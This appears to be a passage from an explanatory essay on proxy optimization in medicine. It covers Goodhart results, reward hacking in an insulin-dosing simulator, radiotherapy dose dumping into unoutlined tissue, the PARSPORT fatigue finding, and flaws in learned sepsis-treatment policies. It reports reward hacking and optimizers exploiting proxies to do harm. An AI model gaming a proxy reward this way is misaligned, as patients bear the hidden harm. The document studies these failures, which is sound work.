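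He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state where the true value is as high as possible, at least one ignored feature is above its floor. Fully optimizing the proxy then cannot reach any of those states. Actual Balance is stronger. It holds if some ignored feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves the true value lower than it was at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either start, but Actual Balance holds only from x = 3 and y = 3.

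Neither condition always holds. Neth gives a case where x + y can be at most 5 and the true value is x + 2y. Maximizing a proxy that counts only y pushes x to its minimum, but this also maximizes the true value, because each unit of y adds twice as much value as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the resource.

Actual Balance is easier to apply in a clinic than the calculation with b because it needs only a ranking of outcomes, not an exchange rate between falls and mmHg. On the ward with the antibiotics, the staff would have to ask whether any number of punctual doses could make up for never turning a patient. If not, they know that full optimization would leave patients worse off than they are now. They would not know how soon this would happen, because Neth's results, like the theorem, describe only where optimization ends up.

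Neth also defines ideal proxy loss as the gap between the best possible state and the state the proxy produces, which is 2.40 in the example. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the state the proxy produces, which is 1.75 from the better start and −0.25 from the worse one. Finding and optimizing the true value is worthwhile if doing so would sacrifice less value than the ideal proxy loss.

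### A few large errors at the top

The theorem concerns features that a proxy omits everywhere, but a proxy can also be right about almost every option and still lead to the worst one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers a finite set of states with values between 0 and 1, and a proxy that may misvalue a limited share of them. If no state has a value of 1, a proxy with a single error can be catastrophic. Clinical software that scored 19 of 20 regimens correctly but gave the top score to the most dangerous one would recommend it every time.

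The result is milder if some states are perfect. With three perfect regimens among the 20, it would generally take four errors to produce a catastrophic proxy, because the proxy would have to mark down all three and give a bad regimen the top score. These results show only that a catastrophic proxy exists, not how likely designers are to end up with one.

The likelihood that selection increases uncounted harms depends partly on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Extreme values are very rare under a normal distribution, but errors in records can have heavy tails. If someone types a systolic pressure of 140 as 14, a rarely used regimen may appear far more effective than it is.

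Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors in a score that is the sum of the true value and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit, a stricter cut-off on the score raises the average true value of the selected options without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a much lighter one, that average eventually drops back to that of a random option as the cut-off gets stricter, because an extremely high score is then almost certainly the result of an extremely large error. When Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score the output of language models, the scores seemed to have light tails, which suggests that the errors did too.

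Independent errors of this kind waste the selection but do not make patients worse off than a random choice would. Selection can do that only when the error is linked to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, so a stricter cut-off drives the goal to its minimum. In one version, doubling the cut-off eventually cuts the average goal to a quarter. A high correlation between the measure and the goal does not rule out such cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) notes that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal can still have an error whose standard deviation is 14% of the goal's. It also describes a setting in which over-optimizing does unlimited harm even though the error averages zero and has a fixed variance.

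### How far optimization can go before it does harm

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested how often a true reward rises and then falls as a program optimizes a proxy for it. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids in which the program moves from square to square, and randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they sampled the worlds and rewards, so it does not estimate how often a clinical system would behave this way, but it does show that the pattern is neither rare nor inevitable.

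Their explanation is geometric. Every policy corresponds to a point in a space of possible behavior, and each reward to a direction in that space. If the angle between the true and proxy directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both rewards. Eventually the policy reaches the boundary of what is possible and has to turn and follow it. The new direction may reduce the true reward, and this risk grows with the angle between the two rewards.

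Neth's example works in much the same way. The angle between x and x + y is 45 degrees, so the true value rises while there is spare resource. On the route in the table, the true value starts to fall exactly where the spare resource runs out.

Karwowski and colleagues use this to design a stopping rule. Designers must specify the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The program then stops when the gain in the proxy, per unit of change in behavior, falls below a threshold that depends on that angle. In their experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it also stopped many runs that were still improving. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of world. Stopping when patients start to do worse would be simpler, but Neth points out that this requires knowing whether the true value is falling, and that the effects may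 be delayed, as with kidney injury.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a related result called Goldilocks' law. If an optimizer's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy can improve on the present situation, however little information designers convey about the true reward. But a sufficiently capable optimizer will cause a catastrophe with that proxy unless the designers convey an enormous amount of information.

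Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure optimization by how far a new policy departs from a base policy, such as current practice. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One of their tests uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a program chooses insulin doses. The true reward reflects the patients' health, while the proxy mainly rewards lower insulin costs. The two were correlated under the base policy. The table gives the true reward in thousands, where values closer to zero are better.

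| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Optimized for the proxy without limits | −599.0 |
| Optimized for the proxy, with a penalty for unusual doses | −73.4 |
| Optimized for the proxy, with a penalty for unusual combinations of patient state and dose | −47.6 |
| Optimized for the true reward | −43.4 |

Without limits, the program's result was about eight times as bad as the base policy's. A penalty on unusual doses only brought the program back to roughly where it started. A single slightly smaller dose hardly differs from a normal one, but over time such doses can carry a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual patient states as well as unusual doses avoided this and achieved 86% of the possible improvement. These results use the best penalty strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by checking the true reward. A hospital that could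 not measure the true outcome would have to guess the strength.

They also prove a lower limit on the true gain. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let D be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much more often the new policy does things that were rare under the old one. With both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)D)].

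For example, if r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and D is 2, the true gain is at least 0.19. If D is 4 instead, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.25.

In the clinic with 20 regimens, D is 19 if doctors used to prescribe all 20 equally often and now always prescribe the top-scoring one. If that regimen scores 1.87 standard deviations above average, the formula guarantees an improvement only if r is above about 0.90. With a lower correlation, the score could be a good guide to the other 19 regimens but wrong about the one every patient now receives. The actual result may well be better than this worst case, but a correlation of 0.8 across all the regimens, which would look impressive in a validation study, does not guarantee that the recommended regimen is better than one chosen at random.

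### What to check in a clinical system

Most of these conditions concern facts that a hospital can investigate, at least for harms that somebody has thought of:

- Do the options differ in how often they cause the omitted harm? If they don't, the harm cannot affect which one is best.
- Does the harm rise with the score? This is the sign of b, and estimating it requires a sample of patients for whom someone recorded the harm.
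- Is the harm serious enough, and different enough between options, for b to exceed 1? Below that, selection concentrates the harm but still does more good than ill.
- Does the harm rise faster near the top of the ranking? An average across all options can hide a few very bad ones with high scores.
- Does a better score use up time, money, dose or anything else that an unscored outcome also needs?
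- How bad could the unscored outcome get before a safety rule, a clinician or a physical limit stopped the decline?
- How far do the recommendations depart from current practice, both in the treatments chosen and in the conditions that patients end up in?

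## How radiotherapy planning moves dose into tissue left out of the plan

Radiotherapy planning comes much closer to meeting the assumptions of the theorem on ignored features than the clinic with 20 regimens does. The software can shift dose in tiny amounts from one part of the body to another, and radiation has to pass through other tissue to reach a deep tumour. That may include tissue for which nobody set a goal, and a randomized trial has recorded a side effect that may have arisen this way.

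### How inverse planning works

In conventional radiotherapy, staff choose a few beams, shape each one to the outline of the tumour and calculate the resulting dose. Intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT) uses inverse planning, which starts from the desired dose and works back to the beams. A doctor outlines the tumour on a scan, adds a margin to form the target, and outlines the organs to protect. A planner then sets dose goals, such as 65 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) in the target and an average below 24 Gy in a salivary gland. The software divides each beam into small elements, often thousands in all, and adjusts their intensities to bring the dose as close to the goals as possible.

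For this calculation, the software divides the body into small cubes called voxels. If wⱼ is the intensity of beam element j, and Aᵢⱼ is the dose that one unit of it delivers to voxel i, the total dose to that voxel is

dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼwⱼ.

A typical objective adds up a penalty for each outlined structure:

F = p₀ × [average of (dᵢ − 65)² over the target] + Σₛ pₛ × [average of max(0, dᵢ − gₛ)² over organ s].

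Here gₛ is the dose that organ s should not exceed, and the values of p set the priorities. F does not include voxels outside the outlined structures, so no dose to them, however high, worsens the plan's score.

In a simplified case, three beams reach a target that needs 60 Gy. Each beam gives the tissue in its path the same dose it gives the target. The first two beams cross organs that should receive as little dose as possible, and the software minimizes the sum of the squared excess doses.

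| Goal for the tissue in the third beam's path | First organ | Second organ | Third tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 Gy | 0 Gy | 60 Gy |
| No more than 30 Gy | 10 Gy | 10 Gy | 40 Gy |
| As little as possible | 20 Gy | 20 Gy | 20 Gy |

In the second row, the third tissue receives 10 Gy more than its goal. Exceeding a goal only adds a penalty to the score, and here that penalty is smaller than the one for sending the same dose through the other two organs.

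### Dose dumping

Planners call the unwanted result dose dumping. In *The Potential for Dose Dumping in Normal Tissues with IMRT*, Reddy, Mazur and colleagues (2008) reviewed 265 plans for 55 patients with prostate, cervical, or head and neck cancer, looking for normal tissue that received more than 85% of the prescribed dose. In 17 pelvic cases, they found a hot spot receiving 85% to 129% of the prescribed dose a centimetre or two under the skin, at the depth where a beam delivers its maximum. Hot spots were related to how deep the beams had to go, to targets lying between organs with dose limits, and to having relatively little rectum and bladder in the beam's path. The last of these fits the formula, because a beam that misses both organs incurs few penalties, so the optimizer can increase its intensity.

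The review also examined plans that outlined only part of the rectum. Where the rest of the rectum lay in a beam's path, it received a higher dose than the outlined part. Both parts are the same kind of tissue, so the most likely explanation is that the plan had no goal for the part without an outline, although the parts' positions relative to the target may account for some of the difference.

Fewer iterations, or rounds of optimization, reduced the misplaced dose. The simplified case suggests that this is because later rounds remove less of the penalty for each gray they move. Suppose the optimizer starts with 20 Gy from each beam, and each round removes a tenth of the dose remaining in the two protected organs. The unprotected tissue receives 36 Gy after five rounds and 55 Gy after 20. The first five rounds move 16 Gy and remove 65% of the total penalty, while the next 15 move 19 Gy and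 remove only another 33%. In this respect, Reddy and colleagues' results from working clinical software match what the hypothesis about optimization pressure predicts, although they measured dose and not injury.

Some hot spots in head and neck plans arose instead because the target extended a few millimetres beyond the skin into the air. Air absorbs hardly any radiation, so the optimizer kept raising the beam intensity to bring that part of the target up to its dose goal. Tissue in the beam's path then received up to 170% of the prescribed dose in plans with seven beams and up to 220% in plans with five. The objective included a goal that was impossible to meet, and outlining more organs would not have changed that.

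### Side effects in the beams' path

Rosenthal and colleagues (2008), in *Beam Path Toxicities to Non-Target Structures During Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy*, looked for the clinical effects of such doses in 160 patients with cancer of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth. Among those who had IMRT, 40% lost hair at the back of the scalp and 30% had headaches. Among IMRT patients who had no chemotherapy, 76% had nausea and 38% vomited, compared with 99% and 68% of those who also received cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug.

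For 60 patients, the researchers had detailed dose measurements, and they searched for the dose that best separated people with a side effect from people without it:

| Side effect | Structure | Average dose above which it was more common |
|---|---|---|
| Nausea and vomiting | Brainstem | 36 Gy |
| Hair loss | Back of the scalp | 30 Gy |
| Inflammation at the front of the mouth | Front of the jaw | 34 Gy |

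These thresholds are exploratory and, because of the optimizer's curse, would probably separate new patients less well. The patients were also not randomly assigned to treatments. But hair loss at the back of the head is hard to attribute to the cancer, and Rosenthal and colleagues report that such side effects were uncommon with older, less precise techniques.

### The PARSPORT trial

PARSPORT, a randomized trial at six UK radiotherapy centres, assigned 94 patients with throat cancer between 2003 and 2007 to conventional radiotherapy or to IMRT designed to spare the parotid glands, the largest salivary glands. Both groups received 60 or 65 Gy in 30 daily sessions. For IMRT, planners aimed to keep the average dose below 24 Gy in the parotid gland on the side away from the tumour. The main endpoint was dry mouth of grade 2 (partial but persistent dryness) or worse a year after treatment.

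| | Conventional radiotherapy | IMRT |
|---|---|---|
| Median patient's average dose to the spared parotid gland | 61.0 Gy | 25.4 Gy |
| Dry mouth, grade 2 or worse, at 12 months | 25 of 34 (74%) | 15 of 39 (38%) |
| Dry mouth, grade 2 or worse, at 24 months | 20 of 24 (83%) | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| Measurable unstimulated saliva from that gland at 12 months | 0 of 25 | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Acute fatigue, grade 2 or worse | 18 of 44 (41%) | 35 of 47 (74%) |

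IMRT had its intended effect, but patients who received it also had much more fatigue during treatment and the following eight weeks. No other acute side effect of that severity differed significantly between the groups. The trial compared many side effects, which makes a chance finding more likely, but a difference this large would arise only about 15 times in 10,000 if the treatments caused equal fatigue. Patients and doctors knew who was receiving IMRT, but they presumably expected it to be gentler, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the extra fatigue.

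The investigators had not predicted this result. They noticed it because staff graded a standard list of acute side effects every week. They collected no data on late fatigue, because fatigue was not a recognized long-term effect of radiotherapy.

### Whether dose to the brain caused the fatigue

An unplanned check of some PARSPORT patients found a possible explanation. The posterior fossa, the part of the skull that holds the cerebellum and brainstem, had received an average of 20–30 Gy with IMRT and about 6 Gy with conventional treatment. Gulliford, Miah and colleagues followed this up in 67 of the patients in *Dosimetric explanations of fatigue in head and neck radiotherapy* (2012). They went back to the scans and outlined the posterior fossa and seven brain structures, which suggests that the original plans had no specific goals for most of them.

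All eight structures had received more radiation with IMRT. The 42 patients with fatigue of grade 2 or worse had received higher doses to the posterior fossa, brainstem and cerebellum than the 25 patients without it. Doses to the other five structures, which included the hippocampus and the pituitary gland, were not associated with fatigue.

This supports the explanation only moderately. IMRT patients had both more fatigue and more dose to the brain, so anything else about IMRT that caused fatigue could produce the same association. But we would then expect some association for all eight structures, and Gulliford and colleagues found one for only three, which overlap. They concluded that the dose to these areas may explain the excess fatigue "at least in part".

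Iyizoba-Ebozue, Nicklin and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional fatigue and its impact on work productivity*, cite two other studies that link acute fatigue to dose in the posterior fossa. Among the 144 survivors with dose data in their own study, they found no correlation between dose to this region and fatigue at least two years after treatment. But they report an average dose there of only about 5 Gy, compared with 23–25 Gy for IMRT patients in PARSPORT. Their result therefore provides little evidence about the effects of the higher doses, and none about fatigue during treatment.

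### The optimizer and the beam directions

Conventional treatment in PARSPORT used a pair of opposing beams from the left and right of the head, which largely missed the back of the brain. IMRT used an optimizer and also sent beams from other directions, so some of the extra brain dose might have occurred with any planning method that used those directions. *Can Intensity-Modulated-Radiotherapy Reduce Toxicity in Head and Neck Squamous Cell Carcinoma?* shows the combined effect in two plans that gave the posterior fossa the same maximum dose. The average dose there was 13.3 Gy with the conventional plan and 25.5 Gy with arc therapy, a form of IMRT in which the machine rotates around the patient.

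Dunlop, Welsh and colleagues (2015), in *Brain-Sparing Methods for IMRT of Head and Neck Cancer*, came closer to separating the two causes. They made two sets of new plans for patients who had already been treated. One set kept the original beam arrangement and added dose goals for the hippocampi, which are important for memory. The other used beams angled to avoid much of the brain. The table gives averages for the eight patients with tumours in the nasopharynx, behind the nose.

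| | Original plan | Same beam arrangement, new goals | New beam directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, average dose | 12.6 Gy | 10.4 Gy | 9.3 Gy |
| Cerebellum, average dose | 34.1 Gy | 29.2 Gy | 28.3 Gy |
| Brainstem, average dose | 36.1 Gy | 32.3 Gy | 29.6 Gy |
| Share of brainstem receiving at least 20 Gy | 91.8% | 89.5% | 75.1% |
| Outer part of the parotid glands, average dose | 29.0 Gy | 29.0 Gy | 32.3 Gy |

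Adding new goals without changing the beams achieved most of the dose reduction in the cerebellum, although none of those goals was for the cerebellum. Some of that dose was therefore avoidable with the original beam arrangement. For the brainstem, the beam directions mattered more. We can't apply these proportions directly to PARSPORT, because Dunlop and colleagues chose patients whose tumours lay close to the brain. Researchers may also have put more effort into the new plans than busy hospital staff had put into the originals.

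Some of the saved dose moved to other tissue. With the new goals, more radiation went through the sinuses beside the nose and the outer front part of the temporal lobes. The researchers considered the temporal lobe increase undesirable in two of the eight patients, even though the average dose to the lobes had fallen. The new beam directions avoided this problem but gave more dose to the parotid glands, which PARSPORT had set out to protect.

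A second randomized trial, DARS, compared standard IMRT with IMRT planned to protect the muscles used for swallowing (Nutting, Finneran and colleagues, 2023, *Dysphagia-optimised intensity-modulated radiotherapy versus standard intensity-modulated radiotherapy*). The trial included 112 patients, according to the Institute of Cancer Research's *Trial results support ‘new gold standard’ for head and neck cancer radiotherapy*. The Hospitalist reported that patients whose plans protected these muscles reported better swallowing after a year, without worse cancer outcomes. This is good evidence that the choice of planning objective affects patients, though it concerns swallowing and not fatigue.

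### Whether IMRT was still a net gain

PARSPORT's results are a reasonable argument for using IMRT despite the fatigue. For every 100 patients, about 35 fewer had a persistently dry mouth at 12 months, and about 34 more had acute fatigue. Many patients would probably accept that exchange, because dry mouth can last for years and makes it harder to speak and swallow, while the trial established the extra fatigue only up to eight weeks after treatment.

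The trial's overall measures did not settle the question. Changes in patients' ratings of their general health did not differ significantly between the groups at 12 or 24 months. Survival was similar. Cancer returned in or near the treated area in 12 patients after IMRT and seven after conventional treatment, but in so small a trial this difference could easily be due to chance.

Leaving the back of the brain out of the planning goals could have done harm even if IMRT was a clear net gain. IMRT with a goal for that region might have kept most of the benefit for the salivary glands and caused less fatigue. In Neth's terms, actual proxy loss can be negative while ideal proxy loss is still large. Dunlop and colleagues proposed a trial to test whether brain-sparing plans would reduce acute fatigue.

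### Repairs

The most direct fix is to outline the neglected organ and set a dose goal for it. *Lumbosacral plexus an unattended organ at risk in irradiation of pelvic malignancies* notes that planners do not routinely outline this network of nerves in the lower back, so it may receive more dose than they expect. The same concern applies to the brachial plexus, which serves the arm. *Constraining the brachial plexus does not compromise regional control in oropharyngeal carcinoma* cites a survey in which 12% of head and neck cancer patients had nerve symptoms after radiotherapy, with more symptoms at higher doses. It also reports that limiting the dose to these nerves did not make the cancer harder to control in the neck.

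Planners can also draw a structure that is not an organ. Reddy and colleagues used such "phantom structures" to reduce the hot spots in 12 of their 17 pelvic cases, and changed the beam angles or dose limits in the other five. Gesundheitsverbund's *How to remove hotspots outside the PTV*, a guide by hospital physicists, describes two versions:

- A ring about 2 cm thick surrounds the target, with a gap of 3 mm. If the dose in the ring climbs too high during optimization, the planner adds a penalty for it.
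- After a first run, the planner turns the region that received at least 90% of the prescribed dose into a structure, cuts away the target and a 3 mm margin, penalizes high doses in what remains, and continues the optimization.

In the guide's prostate example, the second method moved the highest dose back inside the target and lowered it from 106.3% to 104.1% of the prescription. The guide also shows a hot spot of 130% between the mouth and a parotid gland, both of which the plan was supposed to spare.

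A more general fix sets an upper dose goal for the whole body, which penalizes extreme doses to any voxel. But a cap at 85% of a 65 Gy prescription, or about 55 Gy, would not have protected the posterior fossa in PARSPORT, where the average dose was 20–30 Gy. Reducing moderate doses requires a lower limit on a specific region, and someone must first decide that the region needs protection. *Auxiliary Structures-Assisted Radiotherapy Improvement for Advanced Left Breast Cancer* reports that a 20 Gy limit on one extra structure near the target cut the maximum dose there from 38.1 to 21.4 Gy in IMRT plans.

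### Automated planning

Software can now set many of the goals. Knowledge-based planning uses earlier plans to predict the dose each outlined organ should receive, and turns the predictions into goals. Hot spots still occur. In *Investigation of Knowledge-Based Planning Models for Intensity-Modulated Proton Therapy* (2025), four of 31 automated plans for brain targets had a maximum dose in the body more than 5% above that of the manual plan. Adding an upper dose goal for the whole body reduced the hot spot in every plan without making the other measures worse. But the body includes the target, so these figures do not show how many hot spots were in healthy tissue.

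In a lung cancer case in *PlanAct* (2025), a plan from RapidPlan, a commercial knowledge-based system, gave the oesophagus an average dose of 33.3 Gy, down from 35.6 Gy in the manual plan. But its highest dose in the body was 68.9 Gy, which exceeded the limit. The figures for the target imply a maximum of about 65 Gy there, so the hot spot must have been outside the target. The PlanAct system, which automates strategies that human planners use, achieved nearly the same oesophagus dose with a body maximum of 65.2 Gy. In *Knowledge-based model for automated multi-isocenter total marrow and lymphoid irradiation planning* (2025), planners drew extra structures after the automatic run, partly to reduce hot spots.

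Some newer systems predict the dose throughout the scan instead of organ by organ. *AI‐assisted VMAT planning incorporating deep learning‐based dose prediction* (2026) describes software that turns its prediction for a head and neck patient into seven structures, each covering a band of doses, such as 20–40% of the prescription. The planning system uses these bands as goals. *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer* (2025) describes a similar method with ring-shaped bands. The bands can provide goals for tissue that nobody outlined, which should make dose dumping less likely. But the software learns from past plans, so if those plans routinely sent 25 Gy through the cerebellum, it could set 25 Gy as the goal there.

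The lung study found no significant differences between automated and manual plans on any of its dose-volume measures. These measures summarize the dose within an outlined structure, so they can miss extra dose to an organ that has no outline. Gulliford and colleagues had to draw new outlines on old scans before comparing brain doses in PARSPORT.

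## Treatment policies learned from patient records

Radiotherapy software can calculate where radiation will go before treatment, but no similar formula predicts what a drug will do to a patient in intensive care. Researchers have therefore tried to learn drugs' effects from past patients' records. Much of this work concerns sepsis. Doctors raise a septic patient's low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

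Learned policies for sepsis have recommended strange and possibly dangerous doses. Most known failures come from wrong estimates of who would survive. Harm from outcomes the reward leaves out is plausible, but hardly anyone has measured it.

### How software learns doses from records

Researchers first cut each patient's record into steps, usually four hours long. At each step the patient is in a state s, a summary of measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. The doctor gives a dose a, and the patient moves to a new state s′. With five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, there are 25 possible doses. In the simplest design, the reward is zero until the end of the record, then 100 if the patient survived or −100 if the patient died.

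The software then estimates a value, Q(s, a), for each dose in each state. This is the average total reward if the patient receives dose a now and the best available doses from then on. Each value depends on the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, and the maximum covers every dose a′ available in the next state. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. In each state, the learned policy recommends the dose with the highest Q.

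### The optimizer's curse at every step

The software has only estimates of Q, so the optimizer's curse applies at every step, and the errors add up. In the hypothetical clinic it applied only once, when the software chose a regimen.

Suppose that five doses are equally good in every state, and that each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point to the estimated value of each dose. At the last step, the highest estimate is 1.16 points too high on average. One step earlier, the software uses that estimate as the value of what comes next, adds new errors and takes the maximum again, so the overestimate grows to 2.3 points. Over 18 steps, or three days, it reaches about 21 points if we ignore the discount. On a scale from −100 to 100, this overestimate looks like ten fewer deaths per 100 patients.

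The software overestimates the value of a patient state more when few records cover it, so it tends to favor doses that lead to such states. If it overestimated all states equally, the choice of dose would not change. A common correction, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to pick the next dose and another to value that dose.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of inflated values from real sepsis records. With the discount factor used in the paper, a policy that saved every patient would have been worth about 50 points. The model's estimate for its own policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and also to leave intensive care in less than half the usual time. Repeated maximization probably explains only part of this, because models of this kind can also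 be biased towards early discharge.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this type is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They used 48 variables to group patients into 750 states, and defined 25 possible doses for each four-hour step. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, judged at 90 days in Boston and at the end of the hospital stay elsewhere. As a precaution, they excluded any dose that doctors had given fewer than five times in a state.

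The chosen policy had the highest lower confidence limit on estimated value among 500 versions. In the other hospitals, its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the recommended doses.

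The estimated benefit is too large to believe. Without a discount, a value of 84.5 would mean about eight deaths per 100 patients. With the discount of 0.99 per step, a survivor whose record lasts 18 steps contributes only about 84 points, so the estimate implies fewer than eight deaths and perhaps almost none. Actual hospital mortality was 16.4%. If the estimate were right, adjusting two familiar treatments would have at least halved deaths, yet Komorowski and colleagues noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed to reduce mortality.

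### The dispute over its results

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 versions in the original article, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors did.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Their scoring method relies mainly on patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends. For a policy of no treatment, those are the healthiest patients, so its score is meaningless. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That is a reasonable defense of the policy, but a score from a method that can rank no treatment above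 ordinary care is weak evidence for any policy.

Jeter and colleagues also built a version of the AI Clinician, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended neither treatment during long periods when blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a fraction of the data. They also said the critics had picked a single unusual patient, whose own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours. The example shows that a policy with a high estimated value can ignore low blood pressure, but it is weak evidence about the AI Clinician itself.

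Jeter and colleagues also objected to rewarding only survival, which they thought kept the software from learning how the two treatments relate to blood pressure. The reply was that trials of different blood pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and that improving short-term measurements can make long-term survival worse. Blood pressure responds to treatment quickly, which makes it easier to learn from, but as a reward it would be another proxy.

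Both groups agreed that the AI Clinician should not yet guide treatment. Komorowski and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device that directly sets patients' doses, and said it needed testing in clinical trials.

### Why the sickest patients got the least treatment

When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard learning method to sepsis records, the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. Doctors treat patients with high scores aggressively, but many of these patients still die. The records contain almost no similar patients who went untreated, so they don't show how badly such patients would have done. As a result, minimal treatment can look better than aggressive treatment, which has known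 poor results.

Confounding can produce the same recommendation even when some patients did go untreated. Suppose 100 patients look the same in the records, but doctors can see that 90 of them are much sicker. Those 90 receive high doses and 45 die, although 60 would have died without them. The other ten receive almost nothing and one dies. The records show 50% mortality with high doses and 10% with minimal treatment, so the software recommends minimal treatment for everyone. Following that recommendation would raise deaths from 46 to 61. Adding more records of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the mortality estimates without removing the bias.

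Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, found a similar pattern with double Q-learning. Doctors often gave the sickest patients the highest doses of both treatments, but the learned policies rarely did. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors.

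Researchers still cannot reliably rule out confounding in this work. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied a standard check from medical statistics to the sepsis data. The check reweights patients so that groups who received different treatments should look alike. If the groups still differ, the model of how doctors chose treatments may be wrong or may omit something that influenced those choices. Spear and colleagues concluded that either existing studies have a high risk of bias, or the check is too unreliable over so many time steps to assess them.

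Restricting the available treatments can also distort a policy. When Gottesman and colleagues limited the software to recommending for or against a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It could identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The overuse disappeared once it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

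### Six patients who survived

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for recommendations that would surprise a doctor. They used the model to simulate what would happen to selected patients and compared the results with the patients' medical records.

One state occurred 632 times in the training data, and patients in it had mostly normal measurements. Doctors' most common choice, made 161 times, was a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours plus a vasopressor, which doctors had chosen only six times. All six of those patients survived, as did 148 of the 161 who received the most common treatment.

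The survival of all six patients is almost no evidence that the aggressive treatment is better. If it had the same 92% survival rate as the common treatment, all six would survive about 60% of the time. Even if it cut survival to 80%, all six would survive about a quarter of the time. The model did not account for the number of patients behind each estimate. Shrinkage would have pulled the estimate for the rare, aggressive treatment most of the way back to the average.

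Many other states had the same problem. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where doctors had least often given the recommended dose. On average, these recommendations rested on 6.4 observations, compared with 154.5 for the doctors' usual choice. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87 and a large dose in 49. The 100 states made up about a quarter of the training data. Komorowski and colleagues had argued in their reply that the AI Clinician avoids rare decisions, because in over two-thirds of states more than 5% of doctors' choices matched its recommendation. Ji and colleagues' results show that in the remaining states it could recommend treatments doctors rarely chose.

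One of the patients was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Earlier scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were using drugs to remove excess fluid. The policy recommended restarting large doses of both fluid and vasopressor.

In several simulations of her case, the model predicted that she would leave intensive care while still on a vasopressor, which doctors would not normally allow. Of all simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Ji and colleagues suggest two likely causes. The model used only the highest dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who stopped the drug early in the last step still appeared to be on it. The data preparation also cut off long records after 20 steps and treated the cut as a discharge, even for patients who were still critically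 ill.

Comparing average lengths of stay had not revealed this problem. Komorowski and colleagues had checked their model by simulating patient stays, which lasted 14.5 steps on average, close to the 14.4 in the records. Ji and colleagues compared the whole distribution of lengths and found far too many very short stays in the simulations.

### Time steps and missing history

Lu and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and compared the resulting policies. Lengthening the time steps from one hour to four made their main model recommend vasopressors 40% more often. Changing only the random numbers used to start training produced policies with similar estimated values but noticeably different vasopressor doses, so the data evidently could not determine which policy was best.

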